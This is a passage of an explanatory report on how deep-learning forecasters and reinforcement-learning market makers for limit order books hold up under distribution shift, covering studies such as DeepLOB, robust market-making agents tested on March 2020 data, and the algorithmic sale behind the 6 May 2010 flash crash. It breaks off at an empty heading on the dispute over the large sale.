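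The share of variation a model explains is then 1 − RMSE². In calm conditions, this would be 56% for DeepLOB, 24% for the Transformer and −4% for AdaRNN, which would therefore have no skill even before a shock. After a shock, none of the three would explain more than 2%.

The paper does not state how the data were scaled or how far ahead the models had to forecast. If the scale came from the calm days alone, a constant forecast would have had a much larger error after the shock, because the price had moved so far. AdaRNN's error of 0.99 would then be a good result. But AdaRNN also did poorly in calm conditions, on data like its training data, which makes this less likely. The margins on its errors are at most 0.0002, compared with 0.07 to 0.15 for DeepLOB, and a model that gives nearly the same forecast every time would produce margins that small.

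Comparing the models with a forecast that never changes and one that repeats the latest mid price would help settle the matter, but Cao and colleagues report neither baseline. A bank choosing between these models by their errors after a large shock would pick AdaRNN, even though its forecast might be constant.

### Covariate shift or concept shift?

Cao and colleagues define the shift in DSLOB as covariate shift, meaning that the relation between inputs and outcome stays the same, but the design of the shock makes this doubtful. On a calm day, if random orders push the price down, value agents tend to buy and the price recovers. After a shock lowers the true value, value agents sell until the price falls to match it. A falling price therefore tends to be followed by a recovery in the training data, but by a further fall after the shock. The models do not observe the true value or the arrival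 rate of value agents, so they may not be able to tell the two situations apart.

A simple model illustrates how much damage this can do. Let x be a single input and y the price, both scaled to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Suppose their correlation is 0.75 in calm data. The best linear forecast is then 0.75x, and its RMSE is √(1 − 0.75²), or 0.66, the same as DeepLOB's. If the correlation changes to ρ and the forecasting rule stays the same, the error becomes

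RMSE = √(1 + 0.75² − 2 × 0.75 × ρ)

The RMSE is 1.25 if the relation disappears (ρ = 0) and 1.64 if it reverses completely. A model that has learned a real pattern can therefore do worse than one that has learned nothing. DeepLOB's error of 2.25 is higher still, which suggests that its inputs also went far outside the range of the training data.

Covariate shift alone could also have caused large errors, because the network had no examples of such inputs. To separate the two explanations, researchers could train a second model on simulated data from after the shocks and compare its forecasts with the first model's, using only inputs that are common in both conditions. If both models were well trained and disagreed on those inputs, the relation between inputs and prices must have changed.

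### From one stock to another

Tests on real order books are harder to interpret than simulations, but they cover conditions that actually occurred. Zhang and colleagues trained DeepLOB to predict whether a stock's price would rise, fall or stay about the same. They used data from five London stocks, including Barclays and Tesco, training the model on the first half of 2017, tuning it on the next three months and testing it on the last three. They then applied it, without retraining, to five stocks that were not in the training data, including HSBC and BP.

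| Forecast horizon | Accuracy on the training stocks | Accuracy on unseen stocks |
|---|---|---|
| 20 book updates (about 4 seconds) | 70.2% | 68.6% |
| 50 book updates (about 10 seconds) | 63.9% | 63.4% |
| 100 book updates (about 19 seconds) | 61.5% | 61.5% |

Guessing would be right about a third of the time, so the model transferred very well to new stocks. But all ten stocks were among the most liquid on the same exchange, and the test covered the same three months for both groups, so the result doesn't show whether the model could handle a new market regime.

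A model can also raise its accuracy score by recognising a price move that has already happened. The labels compare the average price over the next 20 updates with the average over the previous 20. Suppose the price has climbed steadily from 100.00 to 100.10 and then stays there. The earlier average is 100.05 and the later one is 100.10, so the label may be "up" even though a trader who bought at 100.10 would earn nothing.

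Zhang and colleagues rescaled each day's inputs using the mean and standard deviation of the previous five days, separately for each stock. This probably helped the model transfer, because it puts different stocks on a similar scale. It also lets the inputs adapt to slow market changes. In a sudden crisis, though, the mean and standard deviation would still come from calm days. If a share had traded around 100 with a standard deviation of 1 and then fell to 90 within an hour, its rescaled price would be −10, a value that might never have appeared in the training data.

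Other models transfer less well. In *Painting the market*, Backhouse, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to generate the next 100 states of an order book. They trained one version on data for Alphabet, Google's parent company, and another on data for Intel, both from the second half of 2022. The Intel version performed badly, often repeating one typical price pattern, but on Intel data it still had lower average errors than the Google version on every measure. Results were similar when they compared whole distributions, except that the Google version better reproduced the imbalance between buying and selling.

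The difference between the two stocks is a likely explanation. The tick, the smallest possible price change, is large relative to the price of an Intel share, so Intel's price changes less often and its order book has fewer gaps. The London stocks may have been more alike. Backhouse and colleagues tested only one pair of stocks, and generating a realistic order book is a different task from predicting the direction of the price. Still, a firm that has traded mainly one kind of stock cannot assume its model will work on another, even in a calm market.

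### Small orders that confuse a model

The format of the inputs can also make a model fragile. DeepLOB receives the ten best prices on each side that have orders, skipping empty prices. In the small order book near the beginning, the five best bids have a total depth of 491 shares. If someone adds a bid for one share at 585.31, it becomes the third-best bid and pushes the bid for 300 shares at 585.01 out of the top five. For a model that receives only five levels, the visible depth would fall from 491 shares to 192, even though the book now contains one more share.

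Wu, Mahfouz and colleagues (2021) tested this effect on data from Helsinki in *Towards Robust Representations of Limit Orders Books for Deep Learning Models*. They filled empty price levels with orders of the smallest allowed size, leaving the mid price unchanged. DeepLOB's accuracy fell from 77.3% to 51.4%, hardly better than the 49.4% of a simple linear model. They then trained other networks on the total depth up to each possible price, including the empty ones. A small network with this input was 77.5% accurate with or without the extra orders.

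The extra orders barely changed the market, so this failure came from how the model represented it. In a liquidity crisis, disappearing orders could instead spread the ten best occupied prices over a wider range, and the tenth level could be much further from the mid price than it ever was in training. Wu and colleagues did not test this case, but their solution should help because it would show empty prices as empty. A bank could correct this kind of distribution shift without waiting for new data, which is not true of most kinds.

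### From one period to another

Much of the early research used one public dataset, FI-2010, which covers five Finnish stocks over ten days in June 2010. *LOB-Based Deep Learning Models for Stock Price Trend Prediction* (Prata, Masi and colleagues, 2023) retested 15 models on it. The study then tested the same designs on six Nasdaq stocks in July 2021 and in February 2022, when the crisis in Ukraine had made markets more volatile. It measured performance by F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most of the rises and falls and raises few false alarms. The table shows scores for a basic neural network, two of the strongest models on the Finnish data, and the average of all 15.

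| Model | Finland, June 2010 | Nasdaq, July 2021 | Nasdaq, February 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiNCTABL | 82.6 | 61.2 | 59.2 |
| DeepLOB | 71.4 | 59.5 | 59.5 |
| Basic network | 48.0 | 55.5 | 53.1 |
| Average of 15 models | 61.8 | 57.6 | 55.8 |

The strongest models' performance fell the most, while some of the weakest models improved. We would expect this if researchers had spent years adjusting their designs to the same ten days of data, much as Quantopian's users adjusted their strategies to one backtest. Prata and colleagues also suspect overfitting, but note that the Nasdaq stocks trade in a more efficient market, where prices are harder to predict.

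However, the six best models on the Finnish data were also the six best in July 2021, and five of them stayed in the top six in February 2022. The average score fell by less than two points between the two Nasdaq periods. This is only weak evidence of robustness, because Prata and colleagues retrained every model for each period, using six days for training and the last two for testing. They showed that the designs still worked after training on data from the more volatile market, but a bank would not have such data on the first day of a crisis.

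A more recent study did test a model on later data without retraining it. In *Fine-Tuning an Order-Flow Foundation Model for Sub-Second Forecasting*, Shabashev (2026) first trained a network with 300 million parameters to predict the next order on two cryptocurrency exchanges, then trained it further on bitcoin data from 3 to 5 October 2026 to forecast price changes up to a second ahead. Shabashev tested this model on five periods, the last on 17 October, against simpler models refitted on recent data before each test. The network predicted the direction of the price better than the simpler models in all 15 comparisons.

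The study also measured how quickly the training data became outdated. Training on data that ended 15 days later raised the probability the network gave to the actual next order by about 70% on average. Using almost four times as much data raised it by only 17%. For predicting price direction, newer data helped very little, and a larger dataset helped slightly more. The details of order flow seem to have changed within weeks, while the relationship useful for forecasting prices seems to have lasted. This conclusion depends on one pair of networks for each comparison.

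Twelve days without a reported crisis are a mild test. When Shabashev applied the bitcoin model to two other cryptocurrencies, ether and solana, its forecasts of direction were about 40% weaker, even though its initial training had included both. The model also predicted the largest price moves, which largely make up a liquidity crisis, less well than ordinary ones. Limiting the influence of the most extreme 1% of values raised the correlation between forecasts and outcomes from 0.44 to 0.51.

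A useful signal can fade over longer periods. *Latent Continuum of Regimes in Limit Order Book Dynamics* (2026) added a measure of market stress to forecasts of volatility ten minutes ahead. The measure explained an extra 17.2% of the variation in 2023, 7.5% in 2024 and 3.3% in 2025. A test on 2023 alone would have greatly overstated its usefulness in later years, though yearly figures are too coarse to show whether the relation weakened gradually or broke suddenly. Forecasts an hour ahead held up better.

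The closest parallel in real markets to DeepLOB's reversal comes from models that forecast volatility without using the order book. *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) compared forecasts for 50 assets before and after 1 March 2020. Extended versions of HAR, a standard method that predicts volatility from its recent daily, weekly and monthly averages, were the most accurate before that date. Afterwards they were among the least accurate for forecasts a day or a week ahead, while most other models kept their places in the ranking. The pandemic may not have been the direct cause, because the study links the decline to noise in the volatility measurements and the later period includes much more than the crash. But a bank that chose its model by past accuracy in February 2020 would have picked one that did badly afterwards.

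## Market-making agents tested on data from 2019 and 2020

Unlike a forecaster, a market-making agent has to trade as well as predict the price, and every order it fills may leave it holding shares in a falling market. In *Robustness in Sequential Decision Making under Evolving Uncertainty*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained market-making agents on US share data from 2019 and tested them on the 48 trading days from the start of March 2020, when the pandemic hit the markets. Some were ordinary learned agents, and others followed a robust policy, a decision rule trained to do well under the worst of a set of plausible market models.

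The ordinary agents' performance did not collapse when they traded Apple or Tesla shares, although the robust agents had steadier profits. Every learned agent lost money on shares of McCormick, a spice maker whose stock trades much less often.

### What the agent sees, does and earns

The agent sets new quotes every minute of a 390-minute trading day. It observes 14 variables over the last ten minutes, including its inventory, returns, the spread, volatility, the time until the close, and the number and average size of market orders on each side. None directly measures the depth of the order book.

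It then chooses four numbers: how far below the mid price to bid, how far above it to offer, and what share of the incoming orders to accept on each side. The reward for the minute is

r = (shares sold × ask distance) + (shares bought × bid distance) − (γ/2) × I² × σ² × Δ − trading costs

where I is the inventory at the end of the minute, σ the volatility and Δ the length of the step. The coefficient γ rises towards the close, when there is less time to get rid of unwanted shares. If the agent buys 100 shares at 3 cents below the mid price and sells 60 at 3 cents above it, it earns $4.80 from the spread and pays a penalty for the 40 shares it still holds. Because the penalty depends on the square of the inventory, 80 leftover shares would cost four times as much.

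The reward leaves out any gain or loss on those 40 shares when the price moves. Chen and colleagues prove that this is harmless if the expected change in the mid price is zero and the number of shares the agent trades in a minute is independent of the price move in that minute. The second condition excludes adverse selection, which would make the reward overstate the agent's earnings.

### Training for the worst plausible market

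Chen and colleagues first trained several neural networks to predict the distribution of the next minute's returns, orders and spread. The ordinary agent maximises its average reward under this estimated model, P̂. The robust agent instead solves

max over policies π, min over models P within distance ε of P̂: E_P[ r₀ + r₁ + … ]

For every policy it considers, it assumes that the true market is the least favourable one within the permitted distance.

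The distance depends on how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose P̂ gives a 10% chance of a 1-cent fall, and an otherwise identical model gives the same chance of a 3-cent fall instead. The distance between them is 0.1 × 2, or 0.2. To speed up the calculation, Chen and colleagues add a term, with weight δ, that favours spreading probability smoothly over many outcomes. The resulting version of the distance is called the Sinkhorn cost.

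The robust agent therefore has two settings. Chen and colleagues call ε "uncertainty tolerance", meaning how much uncertainty the agent allows for, and δ "action robustness", meaning how cautiously it responds. In practice they tune ε̄, a shifted version of ε.

During training, the program draws a possible next minute from P̂, generates many perturbed versions of it and calculates

value = max over λ > 0 of { −λε̄ − λδ × E[ ln E[ exp(−G/(λδ)) ] ] }

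Here G is the reward in a perturbed minute plus the estimated value of what follows. The inner average is over the perturbed versions, and the outer average is over draws from P̂. The exponential gives bad outcomes extra weight, much like the certainty equivalent that Bacoyannis and colleagues proposed at JPMorgan.

The formula is equivalent to letting an adversary change the probabilities of the perturbed minutes within a budget of ε̄/δ. If there are only two versions, equally likely and worth 2 and −4 to the agent, their average value is −1. With a budget of 0.001, the adversary can raise the probability of the bad version to 52%, which lowers the average to −1.1. With a budget of 0.1, it can raise the probability to 72%, which lowers the average to −2.3. With any budget above 0.69, it can make the bad version certain.

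But δ also determines how far the perturbed minutes are from the original. At δ = 1 they are on average ten times as far away as at δ = 0.1. For a given ε̄, raising δ therefore gives the agent more varied minutes and a weaker adversary.

One of the main findings of Chen and colleagues is that the caution of the response matters more than the amount of uncertainty admitted. They base this on the fact that raising δ from 0.1 to 1 changed the agents' quotes much more than raising ε̄ from 0.0001 to 4. With ε̄ at 0.0001 and δ at 1, however, the adversary's budget is only 0.0001, so it can do almost nothing. If training found the right λ, the agent's behaviour changed mainly because it had trained on more varied minutes, and a developer might get much of the same effect by adding random noise to the simulated data. An appendix partly supports this reading, since it describes a larger δ as producing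 a more dispersed stress scenario, not a uniformly more adverse one.

### Six simulated markets

Before turning to real data, Chen and colleagues built a simulator from 494 days of trading in Apple shares. They trained the agents in a stable version of this market and tested them in the same version and in five altered ones:

- Price stress roughly doubles the volatility and the spread.
- Liquidity dry-out roughly halves the arrival rate of market orders.
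- Buy imbalance at least doubles the arrival rate of buy orders (about 2.6 times at midday).
- Sell imbalance does much the same for sell orders.
- Fill stress makes the agent's quotes less likely to trade.

The researchers picked one robust agent for its profit on validation data (ε̄ = 0.0001, δ = 0.1) and another for its Sharpe ratio (ε̄ = 4, δ = 1). The table compares the agent picked for its Sharpe ratio with the ordinary agent.

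| Simulated market | Sharpe ratio, ordinary | Sharpe ratio, robust | Daily profit, ordinary | Daily profit, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 38.2 | 47.0 | 1,885 | 1,845 |
| Price stress | 12.2 | 14.8 | 1,899 | 1,847 |
| Liquidity dry-out | 31.5 | 41.6 | 989 | 984 |
| Buy imbalance | 16.9 | 28.4 | 2,644 | 2,649 |
| Sell imbalance | 12.9 | 23.4 | 2,587 | 2,575 |
| Fill stress | 27.4 | 34.7 | 429 | 384 |

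The robust agent had a higher Sharpe ratio in every market and usually gave up only a little profit. The largest sacrifice was about 10%, under fill stress. The full results for the dry-out were:

| Measure | Ordinary agent | Robust, chosen for profit | Robust, chosen for Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average daily profit | 989 | 994 | 984 |
| Standard deviation of profit | 31.4 | 33.7 | 23.6 |
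| Sharpe ratio | 31.5 | 29.5 | 41.6 |
| Average maximum drawdown | −22.3 | −7.8 | −4.0 |
| Average inventory at the close | 6.2 | 2.2 | −0.9 |

The robust agent chosen for its Sharpe ratio quoted more narrowly than the ordinary agent for most of the dry-out day, which helped it win some of the few orders that arrived. It widened its quotes near the close, when leftover shares become costly. Under fill stress, its quotes were on average about 10% wider than the ordinary agent's.

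These Sharpe ratios are average daily profits divided by their standard deviations, without the usual conversion to a yearly figure. A ratio of 31 means the ordinary agent would practically never have a losing day, even in the dry-out. The scenario reduces the number of incoming market orders but leaves volatility, the spread and the chance of a fill unchanged, so it resembles a quiet trading day more than a liquidity crisis.

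The ordinary agent earned 37% more in the market with a sell imbalance than in the stable one, even though the imbalance looks closer to a crisis. In the simulator, the price moves independently of the orders, so heavy selling gives the agent more trades without pushing the price down. The robust agent cut the average inventory at the close from 125 to 53, which would be valuable in a market where selling lowers the price.

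Each scenario changes one part of the market, so any difference in performance can be attributed to that change. A crisis changes several parts at once, and the effects of those changes can multiply, as in the foreign-exchange example.

### Apple, Tesla, McCormick and Twilio

The tests on real data used two actively traded stocks, Apple and Tesla, and two with far fewer trades, McCormick and the software company Twilio. Tesla and Twilio were the more volatile stocks in their pairs.

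For the 2020 test, Chen and colleagues trained the agents on 144 days of 2019, chose the robust settings on the 48 trading days up to 28 February 2020, and tested the agents on the next 48. The networks did not train on data from the shock. The choice of settings may have benefited slightly from that data, because share prices were already falling sharply in the last week of February. For comparison, a separate test used only 2019 data, with the same number of days for training, choosing settings and testing.

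The table gives Sharpe ratios, with the average profit in brackets.

| Stock and year | Ordinary agent | Robust, chosen for profit | Robust, chosen for Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple 2019 | 0.58 (197) | 1.52 (221) | 1.40 (175) |
| Apple 2020 | 1.87 (419) | 4.55 (468) | 5.52 (207) |
| Tesla 2019 | 1.56 (3,298) | 1.39 (3,239) | 4.74 (693) |
| Tesla 2020 | 1.57 (1,394) | 2.41 (1,547) | 3.95 (1,067) |
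| McCormick 2019 | −0.66 (−94) | −0.64 (−29) | −0.64 (−29) |
| McCormick 2020 | −0.73 (−669) | −0.74 (−610) | −0.79 (−721) |
| Twilio 2019 | −0.03 (−10) | 0.32 (73) | 0.50 (54) |
| Twilio 2020 | −0.08 (−74) | 0.43 (92) | −0.27 (−152) |

The strongest evidence for robust training comes from Apple in 2020. The agent chosen for its Sharpe ratio earned about half as much as the ordinary one, but its profits varied only a sixth as much. Trading half as many shares all the time would have roughly halved both the profit and its variation, so the agent must have traded less at the right moments. Its spreads were similar to the ordinary agent's, but it quoted smaller quantities for most of the day and cut them further near the close. Robust agents with many other combinations of ε̄ and δ also beat the ordinary agent on Apple, so the result does not depend on one lucky choice.

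How convincing the gap is depends on whether Chen and colleagues calculated daily or annual ratios. If the ratios are daily, as in the simulations, the standard error over 48 days is about 0.2 for the ordinary agent's 1.87 and 0.6 for the robust agent's 5.52, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. If they are annual, each has a standard error of about 2.3, and the gap is much less certain. In either case, the comparison is somewhat more reliable because the agents traded on the same days.

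### Why the ordinary agent survived

The ordinary agents' results in March 2020 suggest that a shift in the data is not enough by itself to make a learned agent fail. In Apple, the ordinary agent earned more than twice as much as in the 2019 test, and its Sharpe ratio tripled. In Tesla, its profit fell by 58%, but its Sharpe ratio stayed the same.

The test period for Apple stock had many more trades, wider spreads and higher volatility than the validation period just before it. A market maker earns the spread on each trade, so more trades and wider spreads can raise its profit. Whether a shift harms an agent therefore depends on which variables change and how the agent makes money.

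Results differed for illiquid stocks such as McCormick, which averaged 2.6 buy orders a minute, compared with 43 for Apple in 2019 and 56 in 2020. The ordinary agent's average loss in McCormick was seven times as large in the 2020 test as in the 2019 one, and robust training made little difference. Chen and colleagues argue that robustness cannot make up for a lack of chances to trade. An agent that has bought too many shares can't sell the excess until buyers arrive.

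Distribution shift cannot fully explain the losses in McCormick, because the agents had trained on the stock's own thin market and also lost money in 2019. They could have avoided most of the loss by quoting almost nothing. The Avellaneda–Stoikov formula, a standard rule that adjusts quotes to the market maker's inventory, lost an average of only 1.12 in McCormick in 2020. Its Sharpe ratio of −0.72 was about the same as the learned agents', so it probably lost less only because it traded much less. The learned agents may have kept trading because their reward counted the spread as profit and left out later price moves.

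For Twilio in 2020, the choice of settings made the difference between a gain and a loss. The ordinary agent lost money. The robust agent chosen for profit made money, while the one chosen for its Sharpe ratio lost twice as much as the ordinary agent. Chen and colleagues chose both using the same validation data. A trading firm at the end of February would have had to pick one without knowing which rule would work.

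The study classifies stocks as liquid by how often they trade, but a stock can trade often while its order book is thin. Apple had many trades and wider spreads in March 2020, so the results for Apple are not evidence of how an agent would perform if buyers disappeared. McCormick traded thinly, but that was normal for the stock. Neither stock is quite an example of a liquid market that suddenly becomes illiquid.

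### What the fill rule leaves out

The simulations and the tests on real data use the same rule for whether the agent's quotes trade:

p = 1 − exp(−A × exp(−κd))

where d is the distance of the quote from the mid price, and A and κ are constants estimated from data. In the stable simulated market, the ordinary agent's bid was on average 8.3 cents below the mid price. With A = 5.23 and κ = 14.05, p is 80%. Under fill stress, with A = 2.33 and κ = 22.88, the same quote has a p of only 29%.

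The best bid in that market is on average only 1 cent below the mid price. In a real order book, a bid 7 cents lower would normally trade only after the better bids had gone, and by then the price would usually have fallen. Such falls are common over a minute, since the simulator's typical one-minute move is 0.06%, or 12 cents on a $200 share. But by the time a seller reached the agent's bid, the share would often be worth no more than the agent paid. The simulator, however, moves the price independently of the fills, so the agent still collects its 8 cents on average. This probably explains much of the daily Sharpe ratio of 38.

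The tests on real data are somewhat more realistic because the prices and order volumes come from the market. In a minute of heavy selling, the agent buys more shares and the recorded price tends to fall, so the results include some adverse selection. But the fraction of the selling that reaches the agent still depends only on its own quote, whatever other market makers do.

In a crisis, the fill rule could seriously understate the agent's losses. Suppose the agent normally buys 1% of the 10,000 shares that others sell each minute. Selling then triples, and the agent's share of it doubles because half of its competitors have withdrawn. The agent now buys 600 shares a minute, while the fill rule would give it only 300. If the price falls by 20 cents before the agent can resell them, it loses $120 on each minute's purchases, rather than the $60 implied by the fill rule.

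The agent also has little room to protect itself by quoting more widely. In the tests on real data, Chen and colleagues capped the distance of each quote from the mid price at roughly the 95th to 99th percentile of past half-spreads, which was 3 cents for Apple and 50 cents for Tesla. Both the ordinary and the robust agents already quoted near the cap in normal conditions, so they could protect themselves almost only by changing the quantity they quoted. A developer could easily raise the cap, but would then have to guess how often such wide quotes would trade, because the past data would contain few examples.

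Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out adverse selection and competing market makers. Their results are therefore better evidence that robust training can improve inventory control than that an agent would survive a withdrawal of liquidity.

### Training on order flow that changes direction

One-sided selling is much more dangerous in a simulator where orders move the price. In *Deep Learning of Robust Market Making under Regime-Switching Order Flow*, each market order removes one share from the best queue, and the price moves when the queue is empty. The agent's own orders are filled after earlier ones in the queue. The probability that the next market order is a buy changes at random times, on average about every 60 market orders. In a regime with 80% sell orders, 60 market orders include about 48 sells and 12 buys, or 36 more sells than buys. This helps explain why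 the agent trained on balanced flow kept reaching its inventory limit of eight shares.

When the flow began to switch, that agent went from a profit to a loss 39% as large, and the standard deviation of its results more than tripled. A second agent trained on switching flow with two more inputs. One is an estimate, updated after each market order, of how one-sided the flow is and how long the current regime has lasted. The other is a measure of how close the agent's bid and offer are to the front of their queues. In the same switching market, this agent earned 37% of what the first agent had earned in calm conditions.

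The second agent therefore recovered a little over half of the lost profit. The study did not test the new training and the new inputs separately, so either could explain most of the improvement. This matters for a firm with only calm data, because it could add the inputs immediately but would have to invent the regimes for training.

Learning itself did not cause the fragility. In tests that each held the share of buy orders constant, a standard market-making formula became unprofitable once that share was more than about 8 percentage points from 50%. The agent trained only on balanced flow stayed profitable to about 10 points.

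The second agent also coped fairly well with regimes that differed from its training. Its average profit fell by 6.1% when the typical length of a regime varied at random, and by 15.8% when the direction of the flow also tended to persist from one regime to the next. The researchers then trained it further on a pool of 256 scenarios, choosing more often the ones where it did badly and regularly replacing the easiest. Average profit rose by 14% in the first test and 17% in the second, and the standard deviation fell by about a quarter.

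Some of that gain came from extra training. The improvement over an agent that received the same amount of extra training, but on scenarios chosen without regard to difficulty, was 9.4% in the first test and 7.0% in the second. This comparison comes from a single training run.

Choosing difficult scenarios from a pool is a more concrete form of robust training than searching for the worst model within a distance ε, because a developer can look at the scenarios and judge whether they are plausible. But the scenarios in the pool limit what the agent can prepare for. In all these tests the share of buy orders stayed between 20% and 80%, the same range as in training, and traders kept posting and cancelling orders at the same underlying rates. The simulation never included a panic in which traders stopped replacing the orders that had traded.

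### Order books that react to the agent

In the queue-reactive model, the rate at which traders post and cancel orders depends on how many shares are already waiting at each price. *Reinforcement Learning in Queue-Reactive Models* (Espana, Hafsi and colleagues, 2025) uses this model to train an agent that buys a large number of shares. When the agent empties a queue, it changes the orders that arrive next, so the simulation includes indirect impact.

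Two probabilities largely determine how the price responds. If a trade empties the best queue and moves the mid price, the model's underlying reference price moves by one tick in the same direction with probability θ. The whole book then refills around the new price with probability ρ. If the agent buys every share at the best offer, the average change in the mid price is

first move = (1 + θρ) × tick/2

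and the average change at the next event is approximately

next move = (θ(2 − ρ) − 1) × tick/2

Espana and colleagues took θ = 0.7 and ρ = 0.85 from earlier research on France Télecom shares between 2010 and 2012. With a tick of 1 cent, the purchase raises the price by 0.80 cents, and the next event lowers it by 0.10 cents. If ρ were only 0.5, the next event would instead raise the price by a further 0.03 cents or so. An agent that had learned to pause briefly for a better price would then, on average, get a slightly worse one. This effect is very short-term, and over the next 75 events the price tended to fall back for almost every combination of the two probabilities.

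Espana and colleagues report that the trained agent outperformed standard execution methods across several training configurations. This is encouraging, but it doesn't test how an agent trained in one market performs after that market changes. The order book model is also ergodic, meaning that its queues return to the same long-run distribution whatever state they start from. A thin book in this model is therefore always temporary rather than a new regime. A more relevant test for a crisis would be to cut the rate of new orders halfway through the agent's purchase and see whether it adapts.

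The developer would still have to decide how large that cut should be. ABIDES-MARL, a version of the ABIDES simulator in which several agents learn at once, removes the need for that decision because its liquidity depends on the other agents' choices. Market makers could learn to quote less when they expected heavy selling, causing a shortage of liquidity. But the developer then has to specify the other agents' information and objectives. Espana and colleagues point out that simulators with complex interacting agents can be harder to calibrate, and the developer cannot tell from a record of orders why each trader placed or cancelled them.

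## The flash crash of 6 May 2010: a selling algorithm that treated volume as liquidity

After a real crash, regulators can find out which accounts did the trading, as they did for the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices collapsed and mostly recovered in little more than half an hour. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), focuses on an algorithm that sold futures contracts at a speed set by recent trading volume. People had chosen the algorithm's rule and settings, but a learned agent could easily acquire a similar rule from records of calm markets.

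### From 2:32 to 3:08

The algorithm traded E-mini S&P 500 futures, whose price follows the S&P 500 index. One contract was worth about $55,000. All trades go through a single limit order book run by the exchange company CME Group, and no trader is obliged to keep quoting prices. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined every trade in this market on 6 May and the previous three days, using records that identified the buyer's and seller's accounts. They also quote the regulators' staff report at length.

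Bad economic news from Europe had made markets nervous all day. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owned against a fall. The press widely identified the company as Waddell & Reed, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Its algorithm aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time". The sale led to the largest one-day change in any trader's position so far that year.

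High-frequency traders, longer-term investors and arbitrageurs bought the contracts at first. The arbitrageurs sold shares or index funds at the same time, which spread the selling pressure to the stock market. By 2:45 the algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts and prices were falling fast. At 2:45:28, buy orders in the book totaled fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the depth at the start of the day.

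The exchange's system then halted trading for five seconds. It does this automatically when a chain of stop orders, which become active once the price reaches a set level, would move the price by more than 6 index points. Traders could still enter and cancel orders during the halt. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and by 3:08 the futures were almost back to their earlier level.

Some individual shares and funds fared much worse. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Many of these trades came from small investors' orders, including stop orders triggered by the falling prices.

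### Why volume rose as buyers disappeared

Volume is a reasonable sign of liquidity when much of it comes from investors who want to buy and hold. But a large part always comes from firms that resell what they buy within seconds or minutes. Kirilenko and colleagues searched over 15,000 accounts for those that traded often while keeping small positions. They classified the 16 most active of these as High Frequency Traders and the rest as Market Makers. On the three days before the crash, the High Frequency Traders accounted for 34% of trading volume.

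On 6 May these firms traded more as market volume rose, but they would not hold more contracts. The high-frequency group never held more than about 4,000 contracts, or the market makers more than 1,500. Yet according to the staff report, as quoted by FOW, the high-frequency firms traded nearly 140,000 contracts, over a third of the total. They must have resold almost everything they bought, often to each other. A contract that passes through five firms before an investor buys it adds six trades to the volume, even though only the investor is willing to keep it.

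Between 2:32 and the halt, investors building short positions sold 33,944 more contracts than investors building long positions bought. This excess was almost six times the combined position that the high-frequency firms and market makers would hold. Other traders bought most of the excess, probably including arbitrageurs, who could take larger positions because they were selling shares at the same time. Shortly before the halt, the high-frequency firms sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price fell further.

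### Selling 9% of a rising number

On the three previous days, an average of about 5,900 contracts traded per minute. At that pace, the rule would have sold about 530 contracts a minute and taken two hours and twenty minutes to finish. On 6 May the sale took about twenty minutes, according to CME Group (2010). CME Group's figures for each five-minute period show why the sale was faster. The last column of the table shows how many contracts a seller would trade if it kept exactly to 9% of volume.

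| New York time | Contracts traded per minute | 9% of that |
|---|---|---|
| 2:30–2:35 | 14,776 | 1,330 |
| 2:35–2:40 | 32,345 | 2,911 |
| 2:40–2:45 | 49,531 | 4,458 |
| 2:45–2:50 | 55,219 | 4,970 |
| 2:50–2:55 | 41,038 | 3,693 |

A seller that started at 2:32 and kept to 9% of volume would have sold all 75,000 contracts by about 2:52, which fits the exchange's figure. By 2:45 it would have sold roughly 41,000, somewhat more than the 35,000 in the staff report. The real algorithm may have fallen behind partly because it based its selling on the previous minute's volume while volume was rising.

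An invented example shows why this is dangerous. Suppose 10,000 contracts trade in a minute while bids for 20,000 are waiting close to the market price. The algorithm sells 900, or 4.5% of the waiting bids. Later, 50,000 contracts trade in a minute, but bids for only 2,000 are waiting. The algorithm now sells 4,500, more than twice the number of waiting bids. Its sales are five times as large as before, but fifty times as large relative to the bids. Unless new bids arrive within the minute, the price has to fall a long way to attract buyers.

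The algorithm's sales also add to the volume that determines its next sales. Let S be its sales in one minute, B the trading that would have happened without it, and m the number of trades that each contract it sells goes through, including the first. Its sales in the next minute are then

S_next = 0.09 × (B + m × S)

If they settle down, they do so at

S = 0.09 × B / (1 − 0.09 × m)

With B at 10,000, the algorithm eventually sells 989 contracts a minute if each goes straight to a lasting buyer (m = 1), 1,636 if each goes through five trades, and 9,000 if each goes through ten. With m = 10, sales rise gradually, from 900 in the first minute to 1,710 in the second, 2,439 in the third and about 5,900 in the tenth. If m is above 11.1, sales keep growing until the order is finished or something stops the algorithm.

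The value of m on 6 May is unknown, and bad news was also increasing other people's trading. The formula shows that a volume rule can increase the volume it responds to, but not how much of the afternoon's volume arose this way.

### What a learned agent could pick up from calm data

The mistake was to treat high volume as a sign of liquidity, which it usually is. A seller that always trades 9% of volume keeps the ratio of order size to volume constant, so the square-root law predicts the same price move for 900 contracts as for 4,500, as long as volatility stays the same. An execution agent trained on records of ordinary days would probably find that selling costs less in busy minutes. Its reward would then teach it to sell more when volume is high, even if nobody programmed that rule.

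Volume was a poor guide to price around the halt. About 50,000 contracts a minute traded in the five minutes before 2:45, when the price fell sharply, and about 55,000 a minute traded in the five minutes after, when it mostly rose. The same algorithm was selling under the same rule in both periods. For an agent that observes only volume, this is concept shift, because almost identical inputs led to opposite outcomes.

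An agent that also observed depth could have told the two periods apart. A measure of net order flow would also help distinguish a busy market from a one-sided one. But a book with less than 1% of its usual bids would be far outside the agent's training data, so whether the agent responded well would be largely luck.

### The dispute over the large sale

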